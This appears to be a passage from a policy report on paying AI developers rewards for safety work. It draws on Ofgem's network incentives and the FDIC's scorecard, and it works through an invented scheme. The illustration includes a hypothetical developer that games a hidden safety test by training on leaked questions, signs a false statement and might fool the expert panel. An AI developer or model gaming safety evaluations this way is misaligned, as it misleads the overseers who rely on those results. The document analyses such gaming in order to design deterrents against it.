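The companies supply the list of people to survey, as Edison's planners did in California. Ofgem's current rules, set out in its *Distribution System Operation Incentive Governance Document* (2025), include several protections against tampering. All six companies must use the same accredited research firm. They must include certain groups, such as every local authority in their area, and may not choose contacts selectively or offer anything for taking part. If several people from one organisation reply, the research firm averages their answers so that the organisation counts once.

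One weakness is that respondents see, beside each question, up to 150 words in which the company lists what it has done. Another is that a company expecting a penalty would be better off if fewer people replied. Each question needs scores from at least 5 per cent of the organisations surveyed, and if three or more of the five questions fall short, the company's score becomes 7.5, which carries neither reward nor penalty. This rule protects companies from unreliable results. All six companies passed the threshold in both of the first two years.

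The number of responses also varied widely. Ofgem's *Distribution System Operation (DSO) Incentive Report* (2024) records 1,071 for Scottish and Southern in the first year, compared with an average of 242 for the others. Scottish and Southern had the lowest score, 7.42, and was the only company to pay a penalty. It may have given worse service or surveyed more people who barely knew it. Ofgem promised to look into the difference.

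For the panel, each company writes up to 30 pages, gives a 20-minute presentation and answers questions for up to 40 minutes. Five members, two of them from organisations that represent consumers or small energy producers, each give a mark out of 10 on five criteria. Ofgem averages the marks and applies fixed weights. For Electricity North West this gave

0.3 × 6.7 + 0.2 × 7.3 + 0.2 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 6.6 + 0.1 × 6.2 = 6.71

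The first mark is for benefits to customers, and the last is for decisions about when to call on small generators and batteries. Ofgem may change the panel's score if it explains why, but it accepted all six scores in 2024–25.

Three companies with less admired documents scored higher than Northern Powergrid, whose document the panel praised as an example that every other company should read. The members could evidently tell good writing from good work to some extent, which seems to weaken the company's own complaint about rewarding good submissions. They had more trouble establishing results, and complained that companies often described benefits without measuring them. The measurements that Ofgem dropped might have helped with this.

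The average survey score rose from 8.0 in the first year to 8.9 in the second, and total rewards rose from about £18 million out of a possible £40 million to £39.6 million out of £50 million. Ofgem's *ED annual report 2024 2025* (2026) credits tough targets for improvements across the price control and says most companies are doing well under this incentive. But the survey target does not look especially tough. According to Utility Week, Ofgem had no reliable history for these companies and proposed 7.7 because that was the average in recent surveys about the national electricity system operator. By the second year, all six companies had passed the dead band and three had reached the maximum, so those three had no financial reason to improve customer satisfaction further.

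### Straight lines, steps and rankings

Ofgem's two rules are linear between the dead band and the maximum, so each extra point is worth the same. An authority could instead pay a fixed sum for each grade, or pay firms according to their rank. In the next table, three invented firms score 69, 70 and 90 out of 100. The linear rule pays £0.2 million for each point above 50. The stepped rule pays £5 million for a score of at least 70 but below 90, and £10 million for a score of 90 or more. The ranked rule pays £8 million to the best firm, £4 million to the next and nothing to the last.

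| Firm | Score | Linear | Stepped | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | £3.8m | £0 | £0 |
| B | 70 | £4.0m | £5m | £4m |
| C | 90 | £8.0m | £10m | £8m |

If the assessors had given A two more points, it would have gained £0.4 million under the linear rule, £5 million under the stepped rule and £4 million under the ranked rule. B would have lost its whole £4 million under the ranked rule without doing anything worse. Panels can easily differ by two points, so under stepped and ranked rules a small disagreement can shift millions of pounds. These rules also give a firm near a boundary a strong reason to lobby, and make it easy for a sympathetic assessor to help.

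Steps have the opposite problem away from the boundary, where B would have to improve by 20 points to earn anything more and so might not try. Rankings keep every developer competing, and they are unaffected if a panel is equally harsh on everyone. But a developer paid by rank loses money when it teaches a rival a better safety method, and it cannot tell what its work will earn without knowing what its rivals will do.

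Predictability matters because a reward can only influence decisions a firm makes before receiving it. Suppose a developer's board is considering a £2 million safety project. Under the linear rule, it can estimate that the project will add 15 points and earn £3 million. The estimate may be wrong, but the board can weigh it against the cost. Under a ranked rule, the same 15 points could earn £8 million or nothing.

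Ofgem faced this choice in another scheme, which rewarded network companies for how well they consulted the people they serve. An independent panel scored the companies, and Ofgem considered replacing the linear rule that turned scores into money with a more sophisticated one. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity that now has a seat on the panel for local grids, preferred to keep the linear rule. In the summary of its *Submission on stakeholder engagement incentive*, it warned that a more complicated rule could have unintended consequences and would not solve the main problem. It wanted Ofgem to compare the companies with best practice in other sectors.

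This seems right for AI developers too. If a panel gives every company a score of 75, a steeper payment rule only changes how much it overpays them. Outside comparisons could show whether they deserved the 75. A linear rule with a dead band and a maximum is a sensible default, though an authority should expect to move the thresholds after the first few rounds.

### A formula that officials can adjust

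In Ofgem's scheme, experts give a score and a formula turns it into money. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, also lets its staff change a score after a formula has produced it. The FDIC charges riskier banks higher premiums. For banks with at least $10 billion in assets, it uses a scorecard that combines examiners' ratings with financial measures such as capital, earnings and the stability of deposits. The total runs from 30 to 90, and a higher total means a higher premium.

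FDIC staff can then move the total up or down by as much as 15 points to account for risks that the scorecard misses or exaggerates. The FDIC warns a bank before raising its total so that the bank can respond.

The limit reduces what a bank can gain by lobbying, but it also stops officials from fully correcting a badly wrong total. If a bank's figures understate its risk by 25 points, officials can add at most 15. An AI authority could let its panel reduce a test result by a limited amount for suspected gaming, but it would need a separate power to cancel the result if the developer had cheated.

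Judgement enters the scorecard both through the examiners' ratings, which are part of the formula, and through the 15 points. Any difference between strict and lenient examiners therefore affects the premium even if nobody uses the 15 points.

### Seven protections and what they cost

An authority can add protections to either kind of scheme. Most of them deal with one fault and make something else harder.

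| Protection | Fault it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum gate before any reward | Good scores in one area hide a serious failure in another | A large sum depends on one yes-or-no decision |
| Hidden or random tests | Firms work only on what the test covers | The authority needs larger rewards and new questions |
| Several independent judges | Noise, and one judge's favouritism | More experts, who are scarce |
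| Anchor cases | Leniency, and standards that drift between rounds | Someone must score the cases and keep them current |
| Limit on adjustments | Lobbying and favouritism | Officials cannot fully correct a very misleading score |
| Delayed payment and recovery | Failures and false claims that emerge later | Firms value the reward less and carry more risk |
| Protection for self-reported incidents | Firms hide what goes wrong | Some careless firms avoid a loss |

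A gate works best for questions that assessors can answer with confidence, such as whether the developer gave them the records they asked for. Whether a model is safe enough is a poor question for a gate, because assessors will often be unsure and may hesitate to say no if the developer would then lose the whole reward. A gate can also be too easy to pass, as in the gas scheme, where every company passed.

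The random draw of topics described earlier, based on work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, encourages a developer to prepare for more than one topic. Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) explains when such secrecy backfires. If the police can patrol only a small part of a road and fines are low, drivers who don't know where the police are will speed everywhere. Announcing the patrol's location at least slows them down there.

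Suppose an authority can test an AI developer on three of ten dangers, and protecting against each one costs the developer £1 million. If the authority announces which three it will test and pays £2 million for each pass, the developer protects against those three. If it keeps them secret, each danger has a 30 per cent chance of being tested, so protecting against it earns only £0.6 million on average and the developer does nothing. Secrecy works only if the reward exceeds £3.33 million per tested danger. At £3.5 million, the developer protects against all ten and the authority pays £10.5 million. An authority with a small budget may therefore do better to announce that it will test the most important dangers.

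Averaging marks reduces the effect of a judge's bias but doesn't remove it. If one of five judges adds ten points for a favourite, the average rises by two. The authority could drop the highest and lowest marks. With marks of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 90, this lowers the average from 68.4 to 64. But the judge who gave 90 might have understood something the others missed, so the panel should hear that judge's reasons before it discards the mark.

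Anchor cases can help detect when all the judges are too generous. Before each round, the judges score a few old or invented applications whose marks the authority has already agreed. If they give 68 to a case with an agreed mark of 60, they are probably being lenient. Anchor cases would also show whether standards had changed between years. The panel for local grids has warned that it will expect better evidence each year, so a 7 in 2027 may require more than a 7 in 2025.

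That panel also counts only what is new in the year under review. This stops companies from collecting twice for the same work, but it gives a company with two good improvements a reason to save one for next year. An AI authority could discourage developers from delaying safeguards in this way by paying a smaller amount for keeping earlier improvements in place.

### Holding back part of the money

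Failures may come to light after the panel has met. The authority can allow for this by holding back part of the reward, or by requiring the developer to repay it if one does. Holding money back is safer with a small company, which may have spent the reward by then.

Neither method is enough to deter deliberate deception. Suppose a developer wins £10 million by hiding a flaw that has a 40 per cent chance of being discovered within two years. If the authority has held back half, the developer loses £2 million on average. If the authority can also recover the other half, the average loss is £4 million. The developer still expects to keep £6 million, and at worst it ends up where it started. To make the deception unprofitable, the authority would also have to impose a fine of more than £15 million.

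Delay also makes the reward less attractive to honest developers. If a company can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, £5 million in two years is worth about £4.1 million today. The authority can pay interest, but the company still has to worry that officials will find an excuse to keep the money.

The rules for losing it should therefore be narrow. Good reasons include a false statement or a safeguard that the developer never used. Harm alone should not be enough, because even a careful developer can have an accident, and penalising every incident would encourage developers to hide them.

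To protect self-reporting, the authority might promise that a developer will keep its retained share if it reports an incident quickly and fixes the problem, and if it made no false claims in its application. The promise will sometimes help a careless developer.

### An illustrative scheme for AI developers

The following scheme is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. An authority offers each developer up to £9 million a year under these rules:

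1. **Gate.** The developer must give assessors the access they need, report serious incidents promptly and sign a statement that it has not trained its model on the test questions or copies of them.
2. **Formula part.** An outside team sends the model 100 hidden requests for dangerous help. The score is the number it handles safely. Each point above 70 earns £0.1 million, up to £2 million. The developer gets nothing from this part if its model also refuses many harmless requests.
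3. **Panel part.** Five experts separately score the developer's wider safety work out of 100, after practising on anchor cases. Each point of the average above 60 earns £0.4 million, up to £8 million at 80.
4. **Cap.** The two parts together cannot pay more than £9 million.
5. **Retained share.** The authority pays 60 per cent at once and the rest after two years. If the developer lied, it loses the retained share, repays what it received and pays a fine of three times the total reward. Incidents that it reports promptly don't affect the money.

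The formula part is small because the test covers only one kind of danger, and a developer could spend too much effort on the test. The last row of the table shows what each developer would have earned if the whole reward had depended on the test, at £0.5 million a point up to £10 million.

| | Strong developer | Gaming developer | Unlucky developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 88 | 95 | 68 |
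| Formula part | £1.8m | £2.0m | £0 |
| Average panel score | 80 | 61 | 77 |
| Panel part | £8.0m | £0.4m | £6.8m |
| Total after the cap | £9.0m | £2.4m | £6.8m |
| Paid at once | £5.4m | £1.44m | £4.08m |
| Held for two years | £3.6m | £0.96m | £2.72m |
| Reward from the test alone | £9.0m | £10.0m | £0 |

The strong developer has good safeguards and can show that they work. It reaches the cap, which reduces its reward by £0.8 million. Its last eight points on the test therefore earn nothing, so it has little reason to train for the test at the expense of other work. The cap also limits what a developer can gain by influencing the panel.

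The gaming developer saved the questions from last year's test and trained its model on thousands of variations. Without that training, the model would have scored 75. The developer passes the gate because nobody yet knows that its statement is false. The panel finds little monitoring and no research to explain such a good result, so it gives low marks. If the reward depended only on the test, this developer would have earned more than the strong one.

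Even under this scheme, a developer that cheats gains an extra £1.5 million if nobody finds out. If it is caught, it repays everything and pays a £7.2 million fine, so cheating is profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is below about 16 per cent. Rewriting the questions and protecting whistleblowers would help to keep the chance above that level. The scheme does much worse if the developer also fools the panel. If the experts gave it an average score of 75, it would receive £8 million, nearly as much as the strong developer.

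The unlucky developer would score 75 on a very long test, but with only 100 requests it has about a 7 per cent chance of scoring 68 or less. The bad result costs it £0.5 million, compared with £2.5 million if the reward had depended only on the test. It is more exposed to bad luck with the panel, since a panel five points stricter would cost it £2 million.

Fourteen months later, a user discovers a new way around this developer's safeguards. The developer reports it within two days and fixes it. Investigators then check whether the safeguards were in place and whether anyone at the company already knew about the weakness. If the application was truthful, the developer receives its remaining £2.72 million on time. If an engineer had warned managers before the company applied, the investigators must decide whether leaving the warning out of the application was a mistake or a lie.
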